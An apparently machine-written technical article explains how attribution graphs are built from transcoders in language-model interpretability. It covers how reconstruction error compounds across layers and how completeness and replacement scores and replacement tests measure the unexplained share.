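# Unexplained variance in attribution graphs: how reconstruction error compounds across layers and how to report it

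## How an attribution graph is built and where the unexplained part enters

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one output for one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that often match a concept a person can name. Each edge has a number for how much one node raised or lowered another. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the method in March 2025, and several other groups have since rebuilt it for openly available models. The features come from a separate network that approximates parts of the model. The difference between the approximation and the original stays in the graph as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but have no interpretation. How much they hide varies by graph, from very little to nearly everything of interest.

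### Inside the model

A transformer, the standard design for a language model, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Each token starts as a vector of numbers called its embedding. This begins the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that passes through the layers. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back into it.

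Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Each layer contains heads, and each head has a pattern that sets how much a position receives from each earlier position, along with a linear map (the output-value, or OV, map) that determines what information it receives. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the stream by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. Before these layers, a normalisation step divides the stream by a measure of its size. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities.

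Neurons are poor units for explaining a model's computation because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper behind the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch a major impediment to understanding language models. Some researchers still work with neurons. *ADAG* (2026) builds attribution graphs from the MLP neurons of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, so such a graph doesn't need to approximate the MLP and has no reconstruction error, but its units are harder to interpret.

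A sparse dictionary makes the opposite trade-off, replacing the neurons with a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), reconstructs an activation from itself. This makes it awkward for tracing a computation, because SAE features on either side of an MLP are still connected through the MLP's nonlinear neurons, and the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP's nonlinear computation and allow direct connections between features.

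### The dictionary and its leftover

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the true output of the MLP there. An encoder matrix turns the stream into feature activations:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU leaves a number alone if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, which is how most features come to be inactive. The reconstruction of the MLP output then adds up contributions from the features of that layer and of every earlier one:

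$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Each feature therefore has one encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training CLTs, give the same equations with bias terms. (Their printed sum runs only over strictly earlier layers, a small discrepancy to watch for when comparing the two papers.)

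Training minimises a squared error plus a penalty on activity:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $i$ indexes the features of a layer, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all of a feature's decoder vectors, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and $c$. Since $\tanh$ levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strong it gets, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

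The reconstruction error depends on the balance between the squared-error term and the sparsity penalty. Activating a feature that is only slightly useful on some token lowers the squared error a little and adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty. If the error falls by less than the penalty rises, training favours leaving the feature off, and its part of the MLP output is missing from the reconstruction. A smaller $\lambda$ would allow more features to activate and reduce the error, but it would also make the dictionary less sparse and therefore harder to read.

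Size is the other limit. A model may represent more concepts than the dictionary has features, and then some concepts get no feature of their own. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and they still put part of the leftover down to dictionaries that were too small. Their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 88 features active on an average token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. (Normalised error, or fraction of variance unexplained, is the size of the error relative to the variance of the activation itself.)

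A per-layer transcoder (PLT) is simpler because its features write only to the output of their own layer, so the sum above has a single term. For a model with $n$ layers, a CLT with the same number of features has about $n/2$ times as many decoder parameters. The extra parameters allow shorter chains of features. In many models the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, and information has to be amplified repeatedly to stay legible. A PLT needs a new feature for each round of amplification, whereas one CLT feature can cover them all.

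On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the PLT graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT graph collapsed into features at layer 1. The average path length for a capital-city analogy was 3.7 steps with PLTs and 2.3 with the CLT. They acknowledge that if the original model does build up its answer through several layers of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, a CLT graph cannot show it. PLTs are still widely used. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used PLTs with 163,840 features per layer on five Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

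### Two replacement models

The replacement model, as Ameisen and colleagues call it, substitutes the dictionary's reconstruction for every MLP output. Attention runs as usual, and nothing corrects the reconstruction errors, so they accumulate across layers. The dictionary was trained only on activations from the original model, but later layers of the replacement model receive a residual stream that already contains errors from earlier layers. Their features are therefore slightly wrong, and so is whatever those features add to the stream. The final output matches the original model's in some cases but not others.

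To explain a particular prompt they therefore build something closer to the original, the local replacement model. The construction starts with an ordinary run of the original model on the prompt. From that run one records the attention patterns, the denominators in the normalisation steps and the true output of every MLP. The recorded patterns and denominators become constants. Then the dictionary runs on the recorded activations, and at each layer and token position one computes the reconstruction error

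$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

and adds it back to the reconstruction, again as a constant.

This reproduces the original run layer by layer. The first layer receives the same residual stream, so the same features activate, and reconstruction plus error equals the true MLP output. The second layer therefore also receives the same residual stream, and so on up to the logits. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to a diffusion model with image and text streams, presents the construction as three substitutions (normalisation, attention, MLPs), none of which changes the output on the given input. The attention substitution there also needs a small stored correction for floating-point differences.

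The local replacement model matches the original model only on the prompt it was built for. If a word in the prompt changes, the stored errors belong to the wrong input, as Hanna and Ameisen point out. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

The local replacement model matches the original model's logits exactly on the prompt for any dictionary, because the error terms add back whatever the reconstruction misses. If no feature ever activated, the reconstruction would be zero at every layer and the error would be the entire MLP output, but the logits would still match. The graph would contain only input tokens, error nodes and outputs. The match is therefore not evidence that the features explain the output. That evidence has to come from other tests, such as measuring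 how much of the output depends on the error terms or checking whether the original model responds to interventions as the graph predicts.

Attention patterns and normalisation are nonlinear in the residual stream. Freezing them leaves the threshold inside each feature as the only nonlinearity, so credit can be assigned between features without approximation as long as the patterns stay fixed. Because the patterns are frozen, the graph cannot show why the model attended to particular positions, a gap distinct from reconstruction error. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of models, has since added graphs that also trace attention.

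### Nodes and edges

The graph is a record of the local replacement model on its prompt. It has four types of node:

- embedding nodes, one for each input token;
- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each token position;
- error nodes, one for each layer and token position, holding the vector $e^{\ell}$;
- output nodes, one for each of the likeliest next tokens.

Edges start at embedding, feature and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. Between a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$, the edge weight is the source's activation times a "virtual weight":

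$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The middle factor $J$ is the matrix by which the frozen model maps a vector at the source's position and layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. It sums over every route the vector can take, either staying in the residual stream or passing through one or more attention heads, with the recorded attention weights as multipliers. It excludes routes through MLPs, because effects that pass through an MLP have their own nodes. The virtual weight measures how much the vector written by the source, once multiplied by $J$, lines up with the direction that activates the target. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same combination of decoder, frozen Jacobian and encoder for its CLT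 graphs.

For an embedding or error node, the formula uses the embedding or error vector in place of the activation and decoders. An error node therefore has the same kind of outgoing edges as a feature node.

A program finds all edges into a target at once. In Hanna and Ameisen's procedure for PLTs, it places the target's encoder vector at its input location, runs one backward pass through the frozen model, and multiplies the resulting gradient at each upstream node by the vector that node contributes. For an output node, the starting vector is the token's row in the final matrix minus the average row. They trace back from at most the 7,500 most influential features per graph, and from enough output tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. Building a graph takes seconds on their smallest model and a minute or two on the largest.

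Because everything between features is linear, the weights add up. The pre-activation of a feature, meaning its value before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

(Dictionaries with bias terms also contribute a constant.) This identity is the method's main attraction, but it includes the unexplained part. Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 10, with 6 coming from earlier features, 1 from embeddings and 3 from error nodes. The contributions add up exactly, but three tenths of the total comes from vectors that nobody can interpret.

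Those three tenths also can't be traced further back. The original MLP computed the error vector from its input, so the vector has causes, but the dictionary doesn't represent that step and the graph holds only the result. An error node therefore has no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues write that such nodes "pop out of nowhere". The features that supplied the 6 may also get much of their input from error nodes in earlier layers, which the target's own edges don't show. Two summary measures, the completeness score and the replacement score, account for this in different ways.

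Reconstruction error remains even when a graph omits error nodes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) derives a similar sum for its graphs, explicitly assuming zero transcoder error. With a real dictionary this assumption fails, and the edges sum to less or more than the total. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines a graph whose nodes are token embeddings, active features and output logits, with no error nodes. Under that definition, the incoming edges need not add up to the pre-activation, and a reader cannot tell from the graph how large the difference is.

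### Pruning

A full graph is too big to inspect. Around a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two passes, using a measure of each node's influence on the outputs. They take the absolute values of the edge weights, rescale the weights into each node so that they sum to one, and add up the strength of all paths from a node to the outputs, giving more weight to more likely output tokens. The first pass keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence. The second scores each remaining edge by its rescaled weight times the influence of the node it leads into, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total score.

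These defaults typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary, a hand-picked compromise between keeping important paths and getting a graph of manageable size. The choice strongly affects what a reader sees. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, compared with 55 at the default.

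Pruning creates a second, milder gap. Unlike an error node, a feature that falls below the threshold still has a decoder, a set of inputs and possibly a sensible label, and anyone with the full graph can examine it. For someone who has only the pruned graph, however, the practical result is similar, and Ameisen and colleagues count the discarded nodes as error when they score a pruned graph.

A stricter sparsity penalty in training and harsher pruning afterwards both produce small graphs. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) compared the two on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, and found that relying on the training penalty alone was suboptimal, as was pruning too hard. They estimate that a dictionary should have about five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph is meant to show, with pruning removing the excess. Researchers then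 label the remaining features by hand, using examples of text that activates them, and often merge similar ones into "supernodes". The diagram in a paper is therefore usually several steps removed from the graph that the algorithm produced.

### Where the method came from

Most of the components predate the Anthropic paper. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built causal graphs out of SAE features and included nodes for the SAE's reconstruction error. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced SAEs with transcoders, which made the connections between features linear, but did not include error nodes. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues combined transcoders with error nodes, added the cross-layer dictionary and global pruning, and applied the result to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper. Open tools followed within months. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, working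 as Anthropic Fellows, wrote the library that Anthropic released, and they and their mentors described it that November in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025). Neuronpedia, in partnership with Anthropic, let anyone generate a graph in a browser. The interpretability company Goodfire trained its own CLT on GPT-2 Small for *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. In August 2025 Lindsey and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind pooled their experience in the *Landscape* post, by which time users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. They reported that the replications had reproduced many of the original findings and that the graphs generally made sense, but that in many cases error nodes were so prevalent that they could not trace the important circuits.

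## Theory: why a small error at each layer becomes a large unexplained share

Error nodes can dominate an attribution graph even when the dictionary behind it is fairly accurate at every layer. The best dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has a normalised error of about 11.5%, but the error nodes in its graphs often account for a much larger share than that. This happens because errors compound in two ways.

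In the uncorrected replacement model, reconstruction errors compound forward because each layer adds its own error to a stream that already contains errors from earlier layers. In an attribution graph, the activations match the original model's, but errors compound backward during tracing. Each step back from the output may reach an error node, so an explanation with more steps is more likely to reach one. A change to the dictionary can reduce one kind of compounding and worsen the other.

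### Forward: damage in the stream

Write $\tilde{x}^{\ell}$ for the residual stream of the replacement model and $d^{\ell} = x^{\ell} - \tilde{x}^{\ell}$ for the damage, meaning the gap between the original stream and the replacement model's stream. Leave attention aside for a moment. At each layer the original model adds the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$ to its stream. The replacement model adds some other vector $\tilde{y}^{\ell}$, because its dictionary runs on the damaged stream. Adding and subtracting $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, the dictionary's reconstruction from the undamaged stream, gives

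$$d^{\ell+1} = d^{\ell} + \left(\hat{y}^{\ell} - \tilde{y}^{\ell}\right) + e^{\ell}$$

The last term is the ordinary reconstruction error, which training minimises and papers report. The middle term is the dictionary's response to input that already contains error, which can make features too strong, too weak, or wrongly on or off. Reconstruction scores don't measure this response because researchers compute them on activations from the original model.

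The simplest approximation treats the response as proportional to the damage. The first two terms then merge into one, with a gain $g$:

$$d^{\ell+1} = g\, d^{\ell} + e^{\ell}$$

With $g = 1$, later layers ignore the damage and the residual stream passes it along unchanged. A larger gain means that later layers add to it, and a smaller one that they partly undo it. Starting from an undamaged stream, the damage after $n$ layers is

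$$d^{n+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} g^{\,n-k}\, e^{k}$$

The dictionary for the 18-layer model covers 17 layers, because layer 0 has no MLP. In this example, each layer's error has a squared size of 1. If the errors are independent and the gain $g$ is 1, the cross terms average out and the total error has a squared size of 17. If the gain is still 1 but the errors all point the same way, their lengths add up to 17, so the squared size is 289. If the errors are independent but the gain is 1.2, the squared size is $1 + 1.44 + 1.44^2 + \dots + 1.44^{16}$, or about 1,116.

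| Gain per layer | Squared damage, independent errors | Squared damage, aligned errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 24 |
| 1.0 | 17 | 289 |
| 1.2 | 1,116 | 11,221 |

So a 20% gain per layer increases the total error more than perfect alignment does, and it makes early errors matter much more than late ones. In the case where the total is 1,116, the first layer's error contributes about 31% of it, compared with 6% when the gain is 1.

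These are absolute sizes, but the original signal accumulates too. If an error of squared size 1 is 11.5% of an MLP output, that output has a squared size of about 8.7, and 17 independent outputs add up to about 148. The accumulated error of 17 is still 11.5% of that total, so independent errors with a gain of 1 don't compound relative to the signal. Aligned errors do, because they add up to 289, nearly twice the signal's 148. A gain of 1.2 raises the relative error only if the layers amplify the error more than the signal.

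Whether forward compounding is serious therefore depends on whether errors align across layers and whether later layers selectively amplify them, and there are reasons to expect some of both. A concept with no feature in the dictionary will be missing at every layer where the model uses it, so the errors at those layers should point in similar directions. Those errors could then fade or grow. The residual stream grows with depth (exponentially in Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model), so errors from earlier layers should fade relative to it, as earlier information does. But if the error is a missing signal that the original model keeps amplifying, the replacement model has nothing to amplify, and the gap between the two models grows with the signal.

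Equal errors at every layer are also a simplification. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer open model, and reported the fraction of variance unexplained at each layer. In a version with exactly 10 active features per layer, it was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15–19 and under 4% in the last layer. The average across layers was 27.64%, a figure that hides how hard the middle of the model is to reconstruct. (Each percentage is relative to the variance of that layer's own output, so 40% at one layer need not be a larger vector than 10% at another.)

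Sharing one budget of 360 active features across all layers lowered the average error only to 27.07%. The error fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points in the hardest layers but rose in the last nine. By the recurrence above, this trade could help or hurt the final output, depending on the gain, because a reduction at layer 16 passes through 20 more layers and an increase at layer 35 passes through only one.

The linear sketch leaves out several things that matter in a real replacement model, most importantly that features have thresholds. Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 10 in the original run and a threshold of 9.5, and upstream reconstruction error supplies 1 of the 10. Without that contribution the pre-activation is 9 and the feature switches off, so a 10% shortfall in its input removes all of its output. A feature with the same pre-activation but a threshold of 2 would lose only a tenth of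 its activation, so no single gain describes both features. Upstream error can also switch on features that were off in the original run, adding outputs that the original model did not produce.

A damaged stream is also unlike the dictionary's training data. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with zero error on its training distribution might have learned a different function from the model's and fail on other inputs. The further the stream drifts, the less reliably the reported reconstruction error predicts the dictionary's behavior. In a CLT, the effects of damage also last longer than the recurrence suggests. A feature that wrongly switches off at layer 3 stops writing to the MLP outputs of every later layer, so the response at layer 12 depends on mistakes made at layers 3 to 11 as well as on the current damage.

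When an error changes the size of the residual stream, normalisation rescales everything a layer receives. The replacement model also recomputes attention, so an error can change where a head attends and can move from one token position to another. These effects make it harder for the replacement model to match the original output. Ameisen and colleagues call this test a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere can severely degrade the result.

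The local replacement model avoids all this on its own prompt, but forward compounding returns as soon as someone perturbs it.

### Backward: influence and the two scores

In the graph, the unexplained part is a matter of where the causes of an output lead. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with influence, the same quantity that guides pruning. They reuse the letter $A$ for the matrix of rescaled absolute edge weights, in which each row is a target and each column a source:

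$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

An entry of $A$ is the strength of a direct edge. An entry of $A^2$ sums the strengths of all two-step paths between two nodes, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. Adding up paths of every length gives the influence matrix

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms, because edges only run forward through the model and no path can be longer than the model allows. The influence of a node on the output is its entry in the output's row of $B$. With several output tokens, it is the average of their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. (The published pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the probabilities from the wrong side. Read literally, it gives every node an influence of zero, because output nodes have no outgoing edges, so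 anyone reimplementing it should transpose $B$ first.)

The same numbers describe a random walk. The walk starts at an output node, chosen in proportion to its probability. At each step it moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to the rescaled edge weight. It stops when it reaches an input token or an error node, since neither has any inputs in the graph. A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it.

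The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token rather than an error node. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compute it as the tokens' share of the total influence of tokens and error nodes. The two versions agree when every walk ends at a token or an error node. They can differ when a program saves time by tracing back from only the most influential features, because some walks then stop at a feature whose inputs it hasn't computed. Ameisen and colleagues count these features as errors when they build a graph this way.

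The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each output or feature node $t$, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of its incoming weight that comes from error nodes, and let $v_t$ be its influence. The score is the weighted average of the rest:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t v_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t v_t}$$

Output nodes need separate treatment, because $B$ gives them no influence on themselves. It is natural to weight each by its probability, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they prune edges. They describe completeness as the score that gives "partial credit". A feature that gets most of its input from other features scores well even if those features get most of theirs from error nodes.

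A small graph shows the difference. It has one output, a late feature and an early feature, along with tokens and error nodes:

- the output gets 0.5 from the late feature, 0.3 from the early feature and 0.2 from error;
- the late feature gets 0.6 from the early feature, 0.2 from a token and 0.2 from error;
- the early feature gets 0.8 from a token and 0.2 from error.

The walk always starts at the output and visits the late feature with probability 0.5. It can reach the early feature directly (0.3) or through the late feature (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so the early feature has an influence of 0.6, which is higher than the late feature's 0.5.

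| Node | Influence | Share of input from error | Chance that the walk ends in error here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Late feature | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Early feature | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

Every node gets 80% of its input from something other than error, so completeness is 0.80. The probabilities in the last column add up to 0.42, so the replacement score is 0.58. Each node is mostly explained, but 42% of the influence on the output comes from error vectors, which the dictionary does not explain.

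Pruning changes both scores because the discarded nodes count as error. Removing the early feature from this graph raises the share of input that comes from error to 0.5 for the output and 0.8 for the late feature. Completeness falls to 0.40. The replacement score falls to 0.10 because the only remaining path from a token to the output goes through the late feature (0.5 × 0.2). The loss is severe because most of the tokens' influence on the output passed through the early feature.

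### Why longer paths cost more

A simple identity connects the two scores. The walk takes one step from each output or feature node it visits, so the average number of steps is the sum of those nodes' influences, 2.1 in the example. At node $t$ the chance of stepping into error is $\varepsilon_t$. A walk can step into error at most once, because it stops there, so the sum of $v_t \varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the walk ends in error, or one minus the replacement score $R$. Completeness divides that same sum by the sum of the influences. Therefore

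$$1 - R = (\text{mean steps in the walk}) \times (1 - C)$$

In the example, 2.1 × 0.20 = 0.42. Two graphs with the same completeness can have very different replacement scores if one takes more steps to trace back to the tokens.

Suppose a chain runs from a token through three features to the output, and each feature and the output get 0.8 of their input from the previous node and 0.2 from error. A walk back from the output reaches the token only if it avoids error on all four steps, which has probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. This is the replacement score, while completeness is still 0.80. With the same completeness, the replacement score would be 0.64 over two steps and 0.17 over eight. To keep it at 0.80 over four steps, each step would need about a 95% chance of avoiding error.

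Path length here means the number of nodes in the explanation, which can be much smaller than the number of layers. An edge can skip layers through the residual stream, so a path through an 18-layer model may take only two or three steps. A CLT can shorten the path further by replacing several steps with one feature. At 0.8 per step, the seven-step Copenhagen path in the PLT graph would leave $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$, whereas a single CLT feature in its place would leave 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues also mention "chain-breaking", in which the trace stops because the dictionary lacks just one feature in an amplification chain, however good the remaining features are. A CLT has fewer places where this can happen.

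The average path lengths in the literature differ from the mean number of steps in this identity. Ameisen and colleagues average only over paths from tokens to the output, which excludes walks that end in error. In the three-node graph, walks that reach a token take 2.4 steps on average, compared with 2.1 for all walks. In the four-step chain, the averages are 4 and about 2.95. Error also shortens the published kind of average, because long paths are the most likely to end at an error node. A graph with a lot of error may therefore look simpler than a more complete graph of the same computation.

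Completeness also depends on where the error lies along a path. Suppose all the error in the four-step chain is at one node, which gets only 0.41 of its input from the preceding node. The replacement score is 0.41 wherever that node is. If it is the output, completeness is about 0.74, because only 41% of walks continue past it to the fully explained nodes. If it is the feature next to the token, every walk visits all four nodes and completeness is about 0.85. A graph can therefore score higher on completeness because its error is further from the output, even though no more of the output traces back to the input.

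The identity holds only if completeness averages over output and feature nodes. Token and error nodes have influence too, and since they have no inputs, a program that computes "one minus the share from error" for every row of the matrix will give them a perfect score. Every walk ends at exactly one such node, so including them adds 1 to the total weight and nothing to the total error. The identity becomes

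$$1 - R = (\text{mean steps} + 1) \times (1 - C)$$

and completeness in the three-node graph rises from 0.80 to 0.86 with no change to the graph. The replacement score stays at 0.58.

The scores that Ameisen and colleagues published fit the narrower average better. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the completeness and replacement scores are 0.80 and 0.61 with the CLT, and 0.78 and 0.37 with PLTs. The first version of the identity implies about 1.9 steps for the CLT graph and 2.9 for the PLT graph. The second implies about 0.95 steps for the CLT graph, but every walk takes at least one step. The second version could therefore be correct only if rounding explains the difference, and even then nearly every walk would have to end after one step.

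Completeness scores from different programs are comparable only if the programs average over the same nodes. For circuit-tracer, the open library that Hanna and colleagues describe, readers can check this in graph.py, which contains the influence computation according to the PyPI package listing, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. Running any program on a toy graph also shows which average it uses. If the graph's one output gets 0.8 of its input from a token and 0.2 from error, completeness is 0.80 under the narrower average and 0.90 under the average over all nodes.

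### Limits built into the scores

Taking absolute values hides cancellation between positive and negative inputs. Suppose a feature gets +6 from one feature, −5 from another and +3 from an error node, for a pre-activation of 4. By absolute weight, the features supply 11 of 14, so 79% of the input counts as explained. But the two features contribute a net 1, while the error node contributes 3, or three quarters of the pre-activation. Ameisen and colleagues also allow a variant that sets negative weights to zero. This would put the explained share at 67%, and would leave out an error node entirely if its effect were inhibitory. All of these numbers are correct, but a reader needs to know which calculation a score is based on.

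Cancellation also affects features and errors differently. Each active feature has its own edge, so opposing features both add to the explained share even if their effects mostly cancel. An error node is a single vector for a whole layer and token position, so opposing effects within it cancel before the absolute value is taken. A dictionary that splits a small net effect into large opposing features would therefore score better than one that represents the net effect directly, without explaining any more of the model. Errors at different layers are separate nodes, however, so an error of +3 at one layer followed by −3 at the next counts as 6 even though the two have no net effect on the target.

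When Lindsey and colleagues prune a feature from a graph, they add its contribution to that of the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. If the pruned feature contributes +2 to a target and the error contributes −2 to the same target, the two cancel and neither counts toward the score.

Neither score is a share of variance, because variance averages squared sizes over a dataset and the scores use unsquared edge weights on one prompt. Squaring makes a small error look smaller: an error with 11.5% of the squared size of an MLP output has about 34% of the output's length. If that error is at right angles to the reconstruction, and a later feature's encoder is equally sensitive to both, about 27% of the absolute weight comes from error (treating the layer's features as one source). So part of the apparent growth from a small error to a large unexplained share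 comes from switching from squared to unsquared sizes, not from depth.

An error's effect on a later feature depends on its direction as well as its size. A large error has no edge into the feature if the encoder doesn't respond to that direction, and a small error can dominate the feature's input if the encoder responds to little else. Lindsey and colleagues found that reconstruction error and replacement score were closely correlated within a given type of dictionary on GPT-2, but that the relation differed between types. Skip transcoders, which add a plain linear map from the MLP's input to its output, had lower replacement scores than ordinary transcoders at the same reconstruction error. The researchers attribute this to the linear map also passing along errors from earlier layers. Whatever the map gets right reduces reconstruction error, but only the part that came from earlier features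 counts toward the replacement score.

The scores also count some things as explained that a person may not understand. A feature counts in full whether or not anyone can label it, and Ameisen and colleagues say that their interpretations are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when features activate. A path through an attention head also counts in full, although the graph doesn't explain why the head attended where it did. A dictionary with no reconstruction error on a prompt would score 1 on both measures even if it produced the MLP outputs by a different mechanism than the original model does.

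The scores also don't measure accuracy. The local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly whatever the scores are, and the accuracy of the uncorrected replacement model depends on forward compounding, which they don't measure. Lindsey and colleagues made the uncorrected model more accurate without raising the replacement score, the share of the graph that leads back to the input tokens. They fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2 to bring that model's output probabilities closer to the original model's. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The average fraction of variance unexplained hardly changed (0.226 before, 0.23 after), and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. This was one dictionary with one choice of training weights, and they suggest that a different balance might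 do better.

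## Replacement tests: how well the dictionary stands in for the model's layers

Researchers can test a sparse dictionary before drawing any graph. They can measure its reconstruction error at each layer, or they can replace the MLPs with it and check whether the resulting replacement model still gives the same answers as the original. A dictionary can look much better on one test than on the other. The best one Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model leaves only about 11.5% of the variance unexplained at an average layer, but when it replaces every MLP, the model's top prediction matches the original's on half of a set of fairly hard prompts.

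### Error at each layer

That dictionary has an average of 88 active features per token (its L0). The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has three times as many features (30 million against 10 million) and a higher L0 of 235, yet its normalised error is nearly twice as high, at 21.7%.

This isn't a controlled comparison of the two models. Ameisen and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty constant across dictionary sizes for the 18-layer model but raised it with size for Haiku, because L0 otherwise increased. They also trained the Haiku dictionary on about 16 billion tokens, including fine-tuning data, compared with about 3 billion tokens of pretraining text for the 18-layer model.

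An error figure is hard to interpret without the L0, since a dictionary can lower its error by activating more features. An L0 of 88 spread over 17 layers is only about five features per layer. Open dictionaries tend to have higher errors than Anthropic's best. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B leave about 20–30% of the variance unexplained.

The average also hides differences between tokens, as it does between layers in the Qwen model. If every token contributed equally to the variance, errors of 5% on nine tokens and 70% on the tenth would average 11.5%.

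### The full swap

For the swap test, Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from the Pile (excluding books), an open dataset for training language models. They kept a target token only if the 18-layer model predicted it correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out what they call "boring" tokens. When the largest CLT replaced the MLPs without error correction, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. This share rose with dictionary size, and CLTs did better than PLTs.

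The confidence filter almost certainly lowers this figure, because much of ordinary text is easy to predict and even quite different models often predict the same token. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, with its base model. The base model was not trained to imitate the reasoning model, but the two have the same top token at 60.8% of positions. That figure comes from other models and other text, so it can't correct the 50%, but it does show that a match rate over all tokens has a high baseline.

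The other filter, which keeps only correct predictions, probably raises the figure because it removes many tokens on which the original model had no clear top prediction and a slight error could have changed the result. It also makes matching the original model the same as predicting the correct token, since the original model is right on every prompt in the set. A replacement model could predict that token through a different computation.

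### Why 11.5% and 50% are compatible

Whether the replacement model's top token matches the original's depends on the gap between the original's top two tokens, which reconstruction error doesn't measure. If the original model gives those tokens probabilities of 40% and 30%, their logits differ by $\ln(40/30) \approx 0.29$, so an error that moves the difference by 0.3 in the wrong direction changes the top token. If the probabilities were 99% and 0.5%, the same error would leave the top token unchanged, because the difference would have to move by about 5.3.

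The direction of the error also matters, because even a small error can prevent a match if it raises the second most likely token above the first. The 11.5% applies only to input without errors from earlier layers, which most layers don't receive in the swap.

The measured loss of 11.5% per layer can't be converted into the observed 50% by multiplying across layers. The layers add their outputs to a shared stream, so the shares don't multiply, and a share of variance isn't a probability of keeping the right answer. If each of 17 layers kept 88.5% of the signal and the losses did multiply, about 12.5% would remain ($0.885^{17}$), far below 50%. Working backward from 50% would give a loss of about 4% per layer, far below the measured 11.5%.

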